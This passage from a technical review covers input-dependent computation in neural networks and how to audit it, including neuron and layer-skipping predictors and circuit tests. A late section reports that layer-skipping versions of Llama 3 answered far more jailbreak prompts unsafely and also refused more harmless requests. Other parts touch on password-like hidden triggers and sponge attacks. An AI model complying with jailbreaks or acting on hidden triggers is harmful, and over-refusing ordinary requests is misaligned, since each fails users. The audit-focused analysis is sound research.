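Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained MLPs with three hidden layers to compute five functions of two numbers, such as a + b and ab. They added an L1 penalty, which tends to push unneeded weights to zero. At five checkpoints they scored each layer on how far its important weights served one function rather than several. With a fairly strong penalty, the median score in the deepest hidden layer rose from 0.516 to 0.883 between epochs 1,000 and 5,000. Without the penalty it reached only 0.277. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly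 zero, produced less specialization in the deeper layers than L1.

The network's parts specialize by output. The network computes all five functions for every pair of numbers, so every input needs every specialized part. Shi and colleagues' result is good evidence that a sparsity penalty can separate functions, but it doesn't show conditional computation.

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) made the specialization depend on the input. They divided layers of a small image classifier into 4, 8 or 16 groups of neurons and kept only the group with the largest activations for each image. An extra loss rewarded a clear choice of group for each image and even use of the groups across images. Although this loss didn't use class labels, classes from the same broad category came to use the same group about three times as often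 as chance would predict. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

In a control, the researchers used the same extra loss but kept all groups active during training, and selected a single group only afterwards. The groups still specialized, but they depended on one another and did not work well alone. A group's specialization in certain inputs is therefore poor evidence that a model could run without the other groups. Even in the main version, the program must compute every group's activations to find the largest, so selecting a group does not by itself reduce computation in that layer.

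### Sparse firing does not require structured data

Li and colleagues found sparse firing in networks trained on random images and labels. But in Boix-Adsera's experiments, mixtures of experts lost almost all of their advantage at imitating an MLP layer when the inputs were Gaussian noise. These results are compatible if sparse firing and good approximation by experts are different properties.

A layer can fire sparsely without being easy to imitate with a small mixture of experts. Suppose a layer copies d independent random numbers to its output using 2d ReLU neurons, one for the positive part and one for the negative part of each number. Half of these neurons fire on a typical input. Adding 98d neurons that almost never fire reduces the active share to about 1 per cent, but the layer still uses d active neurons. Boix-Adsera's first theorem rules out a close imitation by a mixture with fewer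 than d/2 active neurons and a limited number of expert combinations. Imitation by experts depends on how simple the layer's function is on the inputs it receives, rather than on the share of its neurons that fire.

Li and colleagues randomized the data used to train the network, while Boix-Adsera kept the trained layer fixed and randomized the inputs used to train the mixtures to imitate it. Measuring both properties in one model at successive checkpoints would show whether they develop together.

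### Where checkpoint evidence is missing

The best evidence from checkpoints measures how many neurons are active. It is less informative about whether different inputs come to use different neurons, because the number of active neurons could fall either because some die or because they become selective. More informative evidence on this question comes from Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, who found that neuron groups in T5 take on their functions early in pretraining.

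The evidence is weakest for depth. Gupta and colleagues measured settling depth in finished models, as did Hu, so their results can't show when easy and hard tokens began to settle at different layers. Wei and colleagues compared stages of pretraining in Pythia-12B, but they measured how similar each layer was to the last one, not how many layers each token needed. Curth and colleagues' results on family stories show what fine-tuning can do to depth, but pretraining on ordinary text may not have the same effect.

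Tracking settling depth through pretraining would require a new tuned lens at every checkpoint, because a lens fitted to one set of weights may work badly on another. The final prediction also changes as the model learns, so a token might seem to settle later only because the model has replaced an easy guess, such as "the", with the correct name. Comparing checkpoints only on tokens where they make the same final prediction would remove much of this effect.

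## Predicting the path before it is run

Most tests so far run the whole network first and then work out which parts mattered. A *predictor* has to choose the neurons, heads or layers in advance, from the token or an early state, and use less computation than it saves. A successful predictor makes it practical to skip the other parts. It is also evidence about the network, since a small predictor can succeed only if the choice of parts depends on something fairly simple in the input.

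### Recall and false skips

A predictor that runs an unneeded part wastes some computation. A predictor that leaves out a part that matters makes a *false skip*, which changes the output. *Recall* measures how well it avoids false skips:

recall = important parts kept / all important parts.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for recall. If 5 of 100 neurons matter for a token, a predictor that labels every neuron idle is 95 per cent accurate but has a recall of zero.

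A predictor can have high recall without using the input. Suppose four of the five important neurons are the same for every token and the fifth changes. Always choosing those four gives a recall of 80 per cent. A useful predictor should therefore do better than always choosing the most-used parts.

### Deja Vu

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, built predictors for the OPT family of ReLU models. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who wrote *Prox*.) Their method has four steps:

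1. Run the full model and record which heads and neurons have large outputs. A second run with only those parts, about 15 per cent of the total, gave similar predictions.
2. For each block, train a small two-layer network to predict the recorded parts. Standard search algorithms could also find the neurons whose weights best match the input, but they took at least 4 milliseconds for a block that runs in 0.2.
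3. Make each prediction one block early, while the previous block is still running. This works because the residual stream changes slowly. In OPT-175B, its states in consecutive layers have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.
4. Run only the chosen parts. For each head left out, store the token's state, so that the program can compute the missing keys and values if a later token needs them.

OPT-175B lost no accuracy on average until the predictors skipped 75 per cent of the network, and it generated text about twice as fast as it did with an optimized dense program. Liu, Wang and colleagues skipped only 30 per cent of the MLP neurons in BLOOM, which doesn't use ReLU.

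They also tested whether the token alone determines the choice. They fed its original embedding directly to every block and kept the parts that responded most strongly. Accuracy fell even at 50 per cent sparsity, so they concluded that the choice depends on context. The test is probably too harsh, because later blocks never receive raw embeddings in normal use. A predictor trained on the token's identity might do better.

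Later tests showed serious damage that the original benchmarks had missed. *SVDP* (Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues, 2026) compared predictors on a version of Llama 2 7B retrained to use ReLU in its gates, and included two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP.

| Predictor | ARC-Easy, science questions (%) | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 75.4 | 17.7 | 22.6 | 1.00× |
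| *Deja Vu* | 75.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.64× |
| *SVDP* | 75.3 | 17.7 | 22.1 | 1.64× |

A program has to be right throughout, so a few false skips can ruin it. *SIRIUS* describes a similar pattern, in which input-dependent skipping worked for understanding a prompt but significantly hurt performance on reasoning and knowledge tasks.

Serbin and colleagues' predictor needs no gradient training. It roughly estimates every neuron's gate by replacing the gate's weight matrix with the product of two much thinner matrices. Each neuron has its own threshold. To set the thresholds, Serbin and colleagues add up the squared activations of falsely skipped neurons, weighted by the squared length of each neuron's output vector. Unlike recall, which counts all false skips equally, this sum reflects how much each one changes the block's output.

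### Predicting neurons in gated models

In a SwiGLU model, the product of the gate and the other factor ranks neurons best, but computing it requires both input multiplications, so it can't be used to skip either one, as *SGA-Sparse* (2026) points out.

*Prox* estimates the product using 4-bit copies of the weights and only the largest entries of the block's input. Liu and colleagues found that, for 512 tokens in Qwen3-8B, an average of 82 per cent of the neurons selected using reduced inputs were also selected using the exact products. Removing half of the MLP computation lowered Qwen3-8B's average score on six benchmarks from 76.1 to 74.6, and removing 70 per cent lowered it to 68.6.

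Using the estimates as the activations themselves, instead of computing the chosen neurons exactly, lowered the score at 70 per cent to 44.3. So the ranking of neurons is much easier to estimate than their values. But *Prox* takes the same input as the block and does a rougher version of the same calculation. Its success shows that rounding preserves the ranking, but not that an earlier part of the network had already determined it.

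Another solution is to change the model so that the gate produces exact zeros. Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, replaced SiLU with a function that is zero for negative inputs, then continued training with a penalty that adjusts itself to reach a chosen sparsity. The program computes the gate in full and skips the other two multiplications wherever the gate is zero. If s is the share of zeros, the MLP block needs

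3 / (3 − 2s)

times fewer multiplications, which is 2.5 at 90 per cent sparsity and can never exceed 3. In a model with 0.81 billion parameters, 89 per cent sparsity raised the loss by 0.68 per cent. A second design lifts the limit of 3 by giving the gate a cheaper matrix.

### Why a batch needs the union

Servers usually process tokens from several users together, so that they load each weight once for the whole batch. The batch needs the *union* of the neurons that its tokens use, so a neuron can stay unloaded only if every token skips it. In the toy block of four ReLU neurons, input A needs neurons 1 and 2 and input B needs 3 and 4. Either input alone can skip half of the block, but a batch containing both needs all of it.

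Lomeli and colleagues measured this in a 5.8-billion-parameter model trained for 90 per cent sparsity. The table compares their results with a calculation that assumes every neuron fires independently on 10 per cent of tokens. Under that assumption, a batch of n tokens can skip 0.9ⁿ of the neurons.

| Tokens processed together | Skippable if independent (%) | Unrelated prompts (%) | Consecutive tokens (%) |
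|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66 | 73.5 | 81.4 |
| 8 | 43 | 59.1 | 74.2 |

If every token used the same tenth of the neurons, 90 per cent would stay skippable in a batch of any size, so the drop to 59.1 per cent shows that different tokens use different neurons. Tokens from unrelated prompts share more neurons than a calculation assuming independence predicts, presumably because some neurons fire much more often than others. Consecutive tokens share even more, so which neurons fire also depends on the text. This is good evidence of input dependence, but it comes from a model deliberately trained to be sparse.

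Attention heads don't have this problem, because each text has its own KV cache, so a program can skip a head's cache for one text while reading it for another. *Polar Sparsity* makes use of this by skipping heads. It also sets its MLP predictors to a recall of 99 per cent, but their savings shrink as the batch grows, while the savings from heads do not. It still computes every head's keys and values, so the cache stays complete. In tests that ran only the 30 per cent of heads with the largest outputs, perplexity rose by 5 per cent in OPT-66B and by 37.4 per cent in OPT-6.7B.

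### Predicting which layers to skip

Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*, compared a predictor with a fixed choice. They gave each layer of OPT-1.3B a small controller that used the token's hidden state to decide whether to skip the layer. In a second version, every controller received the same constant input, so it could learn only how often to skip its layer. The two versions produced equally good text for the same number of layers. A linear controller apparently gained nothing from the hidden state, though a larger one might.

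Choosing once for a whole answer looked more promising. For each answer, an oracle picked either the full 24-layer model or a version that ran 12, 8 or 4 evenly spaced layers. It matched the full model's overlap with reference answers (0.342) with an average of 5.6 layers, even though the four-layer version scored 0.249 on its own.

Much of this gain may be luck, because the oracle compares four answers with the reference and keeps the best. Even with no limit on layers, it chose a shortened version for more than 68 per cent of prompts. If all four versions were equally good and their scores varied at random, one of the three shortened versions would score highest 75 per cent of the time. Glavas and colleagues acknowledge the advantage of having several attempts. Sampling four answers from the full model would again be a fair control. A practical system would also have to choose from the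 prompt alone, which the program-of-layers predictor failed to do.

### Adding routers to pretrained models

Training a router on top of a finished model is another way to test whether the path is predictable. *What Layers When* (Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) proposes *GateSkip*, in which a gate between 0 and 1 scales the output of each attention and MLP block. Training penalizes open gates. At inference, the tokens with the lowest average gate values skip the block.

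On two tasks with written-out reasoning, Llama 3.2 1B scored 22.1 per cent with 15 per cent of its computation saved, compared with 1.7 per cent when it skipped tokens at random. The trained model's score therefore depended heavily on which tokens it skipped. Early layers assigned higher gate values to punctuation and the first token, and later layers to content words.

Laitenberger and colleagues say that *GateSkip* keeps over 90 per cent of baseline accuracy at this level of saving. That is true relative to the gated model at full computation, which scored 23.5 per cent. The model without gates scored 31.0 per cent, and the gated model at this level of saving kept only about 71 per cent of that accuracy. *GateSkip* also updates all the model's weights, so its results are weak evidence about the original network.

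Fontanari, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *LRCC*, avoid that problem by training only the routers. They first rewrite each weight matrix as a sum of simple components in order of importance, so that the first few approximate the matrix with less computation. Each layer then has five or nine versions, ranging from one that needs little computation to one that is nearly complete. A linear router selects a version for each token based on the token's state at the start of the layer.

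With at most 90 per cent of its parameters active, Llama 2 7B averaged 62.7 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 55.1 for the best fixed compression and 66.6 for the intact model. Tokens without letters or digits went more often to versions that needed less computation, which is consistent with frequent words having lower computation densities.

Some of the gain over fixed compression may not depend on the token. The routers left some layers uncompressed for every token, and a better fixed choice of which layers to leave uncompressed could also raise the score. Giving the routers a constant input, as Glavas and colleagues did, would show how much of the gain depends on the token.

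### Training with a router from the start

A router might work better if the network is trained with it. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* reports that models with 5 to 6 million parameters learned to skip 20 per cent of token-layer operations without being penalized for depth. But in training, the router only scales down each layer's contribution. The 20 per cent figure comes from the average of these scaling factors, so it could arise even if no token skipped a layer.

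The starting values also explain most of it. The router's initial bias of −1 reduces each contribution by about 27 per cent. With six layers, of which the first always runs in full, the same formula gives

saving = (5/6) · 0.27 ≈ 22 per cent

before any training. Training without a penalty left the figure at 20.4 per cent, slightly lower than it began. When the program did skip MLP blocks, for tokens whose router output was above 0.5, the best measured speedup was 2.3 per cent.

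*Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (Lawson and Aitchison, 2025) makes a stronger comparison, against ordinary dense models with fewer layers and the same estimated computation. Its 12-layer model could skip a span of middle layers for each token, with a wider span for tokens it classified as easier. Gates controlled the skipping, and they stayed almost entirely open unless training penalized open gates. With the penalty, the model skipped more but predicted text no better than the dense models. Later tokens also could not attend to skipped tokens in the skipped layers, which may have reduced accuracy. The paper suggests that larger models might benefit, since their middle layers may be more redundant.

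### Why a router can create the path it finds

Suppose a layer without routing has two identical neurons that each supply half of its output on every token. We then add a router that sends tokens at odd positions to the first neuron and tokens at even positions to the second, and training doubles each neuron's output weights. The layer now gives the same output as before while running only one neuron per token. The router is perfectly accurate, and removing the neuron it picks would destroy the output, but this path did not exist before the router was added.

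Freezing the weights prevents this kind of adaptation, which makes *LRCC* a better probe than *GateSkip*. But a router over frozen weights can still choose between paths that work about equally well, in which case its choice is weak evidence of which path the original model relied on. A stricter test would first record the effects of ablations in the unmodified model, then train a predictor to forecast those effects on new text. *Deja Vu* comes close to this, but it trains its predictors to identify the parts with large outputs rather than the parts that affect the model's prediction.

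## Auditing input-dependent computation

A router added after training can create the path it appears to find, so an auditor can't add one to a dense model and treat its choices as a record of the original computation. The auditor has to reconstruct that record from measurements and ablations. Such an audit might ask three things:

- *Does a claimed path account for the behaviour?* A researcher may say, for example, that a model does addition with a particular set of neurons.
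- *Does a shortened model behave like the full one?* A company may skip layers to save money and say that users won't notice.
- *Are there parts that act only on rare inputs?* Such parts could be decisive on those inputs and never show up in ordinary tests.

In a mixture of experts, the router's log helps with all three. An expert that did not run for a token contributed nothing to it, so the auditor can rule out most of each layer from the log alone. The auditor can also force the same experts to run again while changing something else, and can find rarely used experts by counting log entries.

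Every part of a dense model runs, so an auditor can rule a part out only by removing it and measuring the change. The full model skips no layers, so it provides no reference for checking which layers a shortened model skips. Finding parts that are rarely active requires recording activations. For the dense Gemma 4 model's 1.3 million neurons, at two bytes per activation, this takes 2.6 megabytes per token, or about 770 gigabytes for 300,000 tokens. Counting how often each neuron fires takes far less space, but in a gated model the auditor has to set the firing threshold in advance.

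### A procedure for testing a claim

1. *Fix the claim and the damage measure.* Before measuring anything, write down which parts and inputs the claim covers and how large a change in the output counts as damage.
2. *Choose the input groups.* Include inputs the claim covers, rewordings that should use the same parts, and similar inputs that should not. Match the groups for length and position.
3. *Measure.* Record the activations on every group, and keep the variation between tokens as well as the averages.
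4. *Ablate the claimed parts, then the supposedly idle ones.* These test necessity and sufficiency respectively, though self-repair can make the damage from the first look too small.
5. *Compare with random controls.* Remove random sets of the same size and make-up.
6. *Repeat with a second instrument.* Use a different replacement value, lens or search, since a change of search alone transformed Kervadec and colleagues' estimates.
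7. *Test on new data.* Use inputs that played no part in choosing the neurons, layers or thresholds.

Suppose the claim is that a model does addition with 2,000 particular neurons. These made-up results, in total variation distance from the intact model's output, would support it:

| Neurons removed | Change on addition | Change on other text |
|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 claimed neurons | 0.60 | 0.04 |
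| 2,000 random neurons | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All except the claimed neurons | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If removing the claimed neurons also changed the model's results on other text by 0.60, they would be important but not specific to addition. If removing all the other neurons changed its results on addition by 0.80, the claimed neurons would be necessary but far from sufficient.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned several of these steps into statistical tests. (This is a different Shi from the one who studied multitask networks.) They test a *circuit*, a claimed path through a model's heads and MLP blocks, against three strict standards:

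- *Equivalence:* the circuit alone should beat the full model on about half of the examples and lose on the other half.
- *Independence:* once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- *Minimality:* every edge in the circuit should matter more than an edge added at random.

Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in studies of trained models, one passed independence and minimality, one passed only minimality, and the two from GPT-2 passed none. One of the GPT-2 circuits, which compares years, could lose about half its edges and still match the full model just as well.

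A looser test compares the circuit with random circuits. If an auditor draws 100 of these, the claimed circuit has to beat at least 96 to show, at the 5 per cent significance level, that it beats 90 per cent of all such circuits. Testing many candidates requires a correction, because an auditor who tests 20 worthless paths at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of approving at least one, if the tests are independent. Shi and colleagues correct for this by dividing the significance level by the number of edges they test.

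Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds. A circuit passes when the test detects no discrepancy, which is more likely with a small sample. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. The equivalence test also counts only wins and losses, so a circuit that wins narrowly on half of the examples and fails badly on the rest would pass.

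Their results also show why a second instrument is necessary. When the replacement values came from a similar sentence with key words changed, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone, for both GPT-2 circuits. This didn't happen when they used zeros as the replacement values.

### What a sample can rule out

If a failure has probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence:

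p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no failures in 3,000 trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. A single failure would raise it to 0.16 per cent. A service with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would have a 5 per cent chance of passing a 3,000-trial test without a failure. If it handled a million requests a day, it would fail on about 1,000 of them.

The bound applies to the mixture of inputs in the sample, and it is much weaker for any small group within it. If 1 per cent of the 3,000 trials are medical questions, no failures among those 30 is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent. An auditor who cares about medical questions has to sample them separately.

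The same calculation shows how much text an auditor needs to find a rare neuron. In T5-Base, for example, Li and colleagues measured a neuron that fires on about 0.001 per cent of tokens. A 95 per cent chance of seeing such a neuron fire at least once requires

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000 independent tokens.

If a model had 1,000 neurons this rare, a sample of that size would miss about 50 of them. A 95 per cent chance of seeing all 1,000 fire at least once would require nearly a million tokens, and a single firing shows only that a neuron isn't dead.

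Tokens from the same document are not independent. Li and colleagues used 409,600 tokens, from 800 examples of 512 tokens each. If those tokens had been independent, the chance of seeing a neuron that fires on 0.001 per cent of tokens would have been 98 per cent. But suppose the neuron responds to a subject that comes up in one document in 1,000, and fires on 1 per cent of the tokens there. Its overall frequency is still 0.001 per cent, but the chance that 800 documents include that subject is only 55 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 3,000 documents, or 1.5 million tokens.

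Random sampling also can't find a part that responds only to something like a password. An auditor who suspects such a part exists has to use another method, such as searching for inputs that make a silent neuron fire.

### Exit thresholds with a risk limit

When a company uses early exit to shorten a model's computation, it can choose the exit threshold so that the expected loss in output quality stays below a limit. CALM introduced this kind of guarantee for language models. *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans et al., 2024) developed it further and also applied it to image models.

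They define *risk* as the average loss of the early-exit model minus the average loss of the full model. If the calibration examples have no correct answers attached, the full model's own predictions can take their place. The simpler of their two methods picks the lowest exit threshold λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where R(λ) is the average risk on n calibration examples, B is the largest possible loss and ε is the tolerated risk. The second term is a margin for the limited sample. If B is 1 and ε is 0.05, the measured risk has to be at most 0.0405 with 100 examples, or 0.049 with 1,000.

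This method limits the risk only on average across possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can still give a bad threshold. The stricter method replaces the measured risk with an upper confidence bound, which keeps the true risk below ε with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. Jazbec and colleagues tested both on four image classifiers, using 100 calibration images and allowing the error rate to rise by up to 5 percentage points. The classifiers ran 61 per cent fewer layers on average with the simpler method and 46 per cent fewer with the stricter one.

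Like CALM's guarantee, both hold only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Suppose early exit adds 1 percentage point to the error rate on easy questions and 20 points on hard ones. If 10 per cent of the calibration questions are hard, the average rise is 2.9 points, which is below a limit of 5. If half of the users' questions are hard, the average rise is 10.5 points. The company couldn't detect this from the threshold or the calibration data, so it has to keep checking a sample of real traffic against the full model.

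The methods also assume that later exits are at least as good as earlier ones on average, but this can fail. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) gave Llama models prompts containing worked examples, some with deliberately wrong answers. When the examples were wrong, the models often did better at an intermediate layer than at the last one, so a threshold chosen to match the full model would have preserved its mistakes.

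Wynn and colleagues instead measured risk against the answer the same model gave when shown no examples, and used that answer whenever no layer was confident enough. The resulting risk did not consistently rise or fall with the threshold, so they went back to the statistical framework CALM used, which doesn't require it to. Their guarantee still assumes that new data resemble the calibration data.

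### Skipped layers and unsafe answers

A guarantee covers only the loss someone chose to measure, and most studies of skipping measure accuracy. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested whether two layer-skipping versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct still refused harmful requests. Luo, Wang and Yan developed both versions, which keep the original weights frozen. Their FlexiDepth (*Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, 2025) adds routers that can send a token past any of the last 16 layers, and small trained networks called adapters that replace the skipped MLP blocks. Their *DiffSkip* (2025) uses a similar design but skips only MLP blocks.

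The first five rows of the table give the percentage of harmful requests that led to an unsafe answer, as judged by a separate model. XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

| Test | Full model | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, unsafe (%) | 8.33 | 41.67 | 31.25 |
| HarmBench, unsafe (%) | 3.77 | 11.95 | 11.95 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks, unsafe (%) | 9.00 | 55.44 | 45.56 |
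| JailbreakBench attacks, unsafe (%) | 4.50 | 41.00 | 34.50 |
| StrongREJECT, unsafe (%) | 0.32 | 1.60 | 2.24 |
| XSTest, harmless requests refused (%) | 4.40 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
| MMLU, accuracy (%) | 66.95 | 65.52 | 63.43 |
| GSM8K, accuracy (%) | 70.36 | 65.66 | 63.28 |

FlexiDepth lost less than two points on MMLU, but its rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak was five times as high as the full model's. An audit based on general benchmarks would have missed the increase in unsafe answers. Both versions also refused more harmless requests, so they had not simply become more willing to answer.

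The WildJailbreak rates come from 96 prompts, on which the full model gave 8 unsafe answers, FlexiDepth 40 and DiffSkip 30. With so few prompts, the 95 per cent intervals are roughly 4 to 16 per cent for the full model, 32 to 52 for FlexiDepth and 23 to 41 for DiffSkip. Both shortened models clearly gave unsafe answers more often than the full model, but the difference between the two may be due to chance. DiffSkip also fell into repetitive loops in 92 per cent of its answers on this test, which makes its rate harder to interpret.

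Li and Harris then restored the layers that FlexiDepth would have skipped, while the model read the prompt, while it wrote the answer, or during both.

| Layers restored | WildJailbreak, unsafe (%) | HarmBench, unsafe (%) | XSTest, refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.67 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6 | 5.0 | 27.6 |
| While writing the answer | 36.4 | 13.2 | 4.8 |
| Both | 7.6 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

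Restoring layers for the prompt removed most of the unsafe answers but more than doubled the refusals of harmless requests. Restoring them only for the answer barely helped, and on HarmBench the unsafe rate rose slightly. The WildJailbreak comparison is rough because the first row probably comes from a different set of prompts. The three restored rates are possible with a set of 250 prompts, but the first row's 41.67 per cent is not.

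The choice of layer mattered too. When Li and Harris restored one layer at a time for the prompt, restoring layer 18 or 20 lowered the unsafe rate from 50.0 to 21.9 per cent, while restoring layer 23 lowered it only to 46.9 per cent and layer 32 had no effect. These rates match 16, 7 and 15 unsafe answers out of 32, so small differences between layers mean little.

A model can also comply with a request that its internal state marks as harmful. A simple classifier could identify harmful requests well from the state at layer 16. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts led to harmful answers even though the state at layer 20 marked them as dangerous. Skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer for 6 combinations of prompt and layer, while 170 other refusals did not change. An auditor who checked only whether harmful requests can still be identified from the shortened model's internal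 state would therefore miss some of the damage.

### Separating skipping from added training

A layer-skipping model usually differs from the original both in skipping layers and in having been trained further. Separating the two effects ideally takes four versions: the original, the original with layers skipped, the further-trained model with every layer running, and the further-trained model with layers skipped. The second often performs too poorly to be useful. For example, DiffSkip kept only 23 per cent of its benchmark performance when Luo and colleagues left out its adapters.

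The restoration test comes close to the third version. With every layer running for both prompt and answer, FlexiDepth's unsafe rate was 7.6 per cent, about the same as the original model's 8.33. The harm therefore seems to arise when tokens take the skipping path. But a token that skips a layer loses the layer's computation and gains the output of an adapter, which was trained on general conversation data. The test can't show which change causes the unsafe answers. Running the adapters alongside the full layers would help separate the two, as would retraining the adapters on data that includes refusals.

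Restoring a layer does not exactly recreate the original either, because FlexiDepth multiplies the output of each MLP block it runs by the router's score. A block with a score of 0.6 adds only 60 per cent of its usual vector.

Luo and colleagues compared FlexiDepth's accuracy with that of a Llama 3 model whose weights were all fine-tuned on the same data. The fully fine-tuned model scored 55.4 per cent on GSM8K, while FlexiDepth scored 69.5 per cent with four layers skipped, so the data alone do not explain FlexiDepth's score. An auditor could make the same comparison for unsafe answers, although fine-tuning every weight changes a model much more than adding adapters does.

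Further training can also change which path a model takes. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) describes training SkipGPT, a layer-skipping method, in two stages. After the first stage, which trained the router, the model ran 80.75 per cent of its modules. The second stage froze the router and trained LoRA matrices, which changed the states the router received, and the model then ran 97.44 per cent. An audit of the model after the first stage would therefore be of little use for understanding it after the second.

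### Inputs that raise the cost

An audit of computation should also cover inputs designed to make a model use more time and energy. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed that inputs of the same length can differ greatly in how much of each they use. In language models, the designed inputs often increased both by a factor of about 30. Part of the difference comes from the number of tokens the model processes or writes, and part from hardware that saves energy by skipping zeros, since an input that activates more neurons leaves fewer zeros to skip. According to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), such attacks have become steadily more effective.

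A dense model that runs every neuron and layer in full is not vulnerable to the second effect, but adding input-dependent skipping makes it vulnerable. Shumailov and colleagues recommend planning for the worst case instead of the average. For a layer-skipping model, the worst case per token is running the full model plus the routers, and the number of tokens needs a separate limit.

Computation per response can rise without an attacker. On WildJailbreak, FlexiDepth used 78 per cent more arithmetic per response than the full model, even though it skipped layers, because its answers averaged 358 tokens instead of 123. Skipping layers also doesn't guarantee that each token is generated faster. In a separate timing test, FlexiDepth ran 89 per cent of its layers on average, but each token took 1.94 per cent longer than when the program bypassed the routers and ran every layer.

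### What an audit report should state

An audit report should identify the exact weights and software, the claim, the inputs and how the auditor sampled them, the damage measure, the replacement values used in ablations, and the results for the random controls. It should give the number of independent trials behind each failure rate, separate results for the most important groups, and the number of other paths or thresholds the auditor tried. For a shortened model, it should include unsafe answers, wrongful refusals and worst-case compute as well as accuracy.

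A justified finding might read: "On 3,000 independently sampled customer questions, skipping these layers never changed an acceptable answer into an unacceptable one. With 95 per cent confidence, the rate of such changes on questions sampled the same way is below 0.1 per cent." This evidence would not justify saying that the model doesn't need those layers. They might matter for requests outside the sample, or the remaining layers might be compensating for their loss.

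An audit of this kind cannot prove that a part of the model is idle on every possible input, that the claimed path is the only one that can produce a behaviour, or that the results will still hold after further training. In a ReLU model, exact zeros can show that a neuron was inactive on the inputs tested. Showing that it is inactive on all inputs requires a mathematical proof about the weights, and a larger sample would not be enough.
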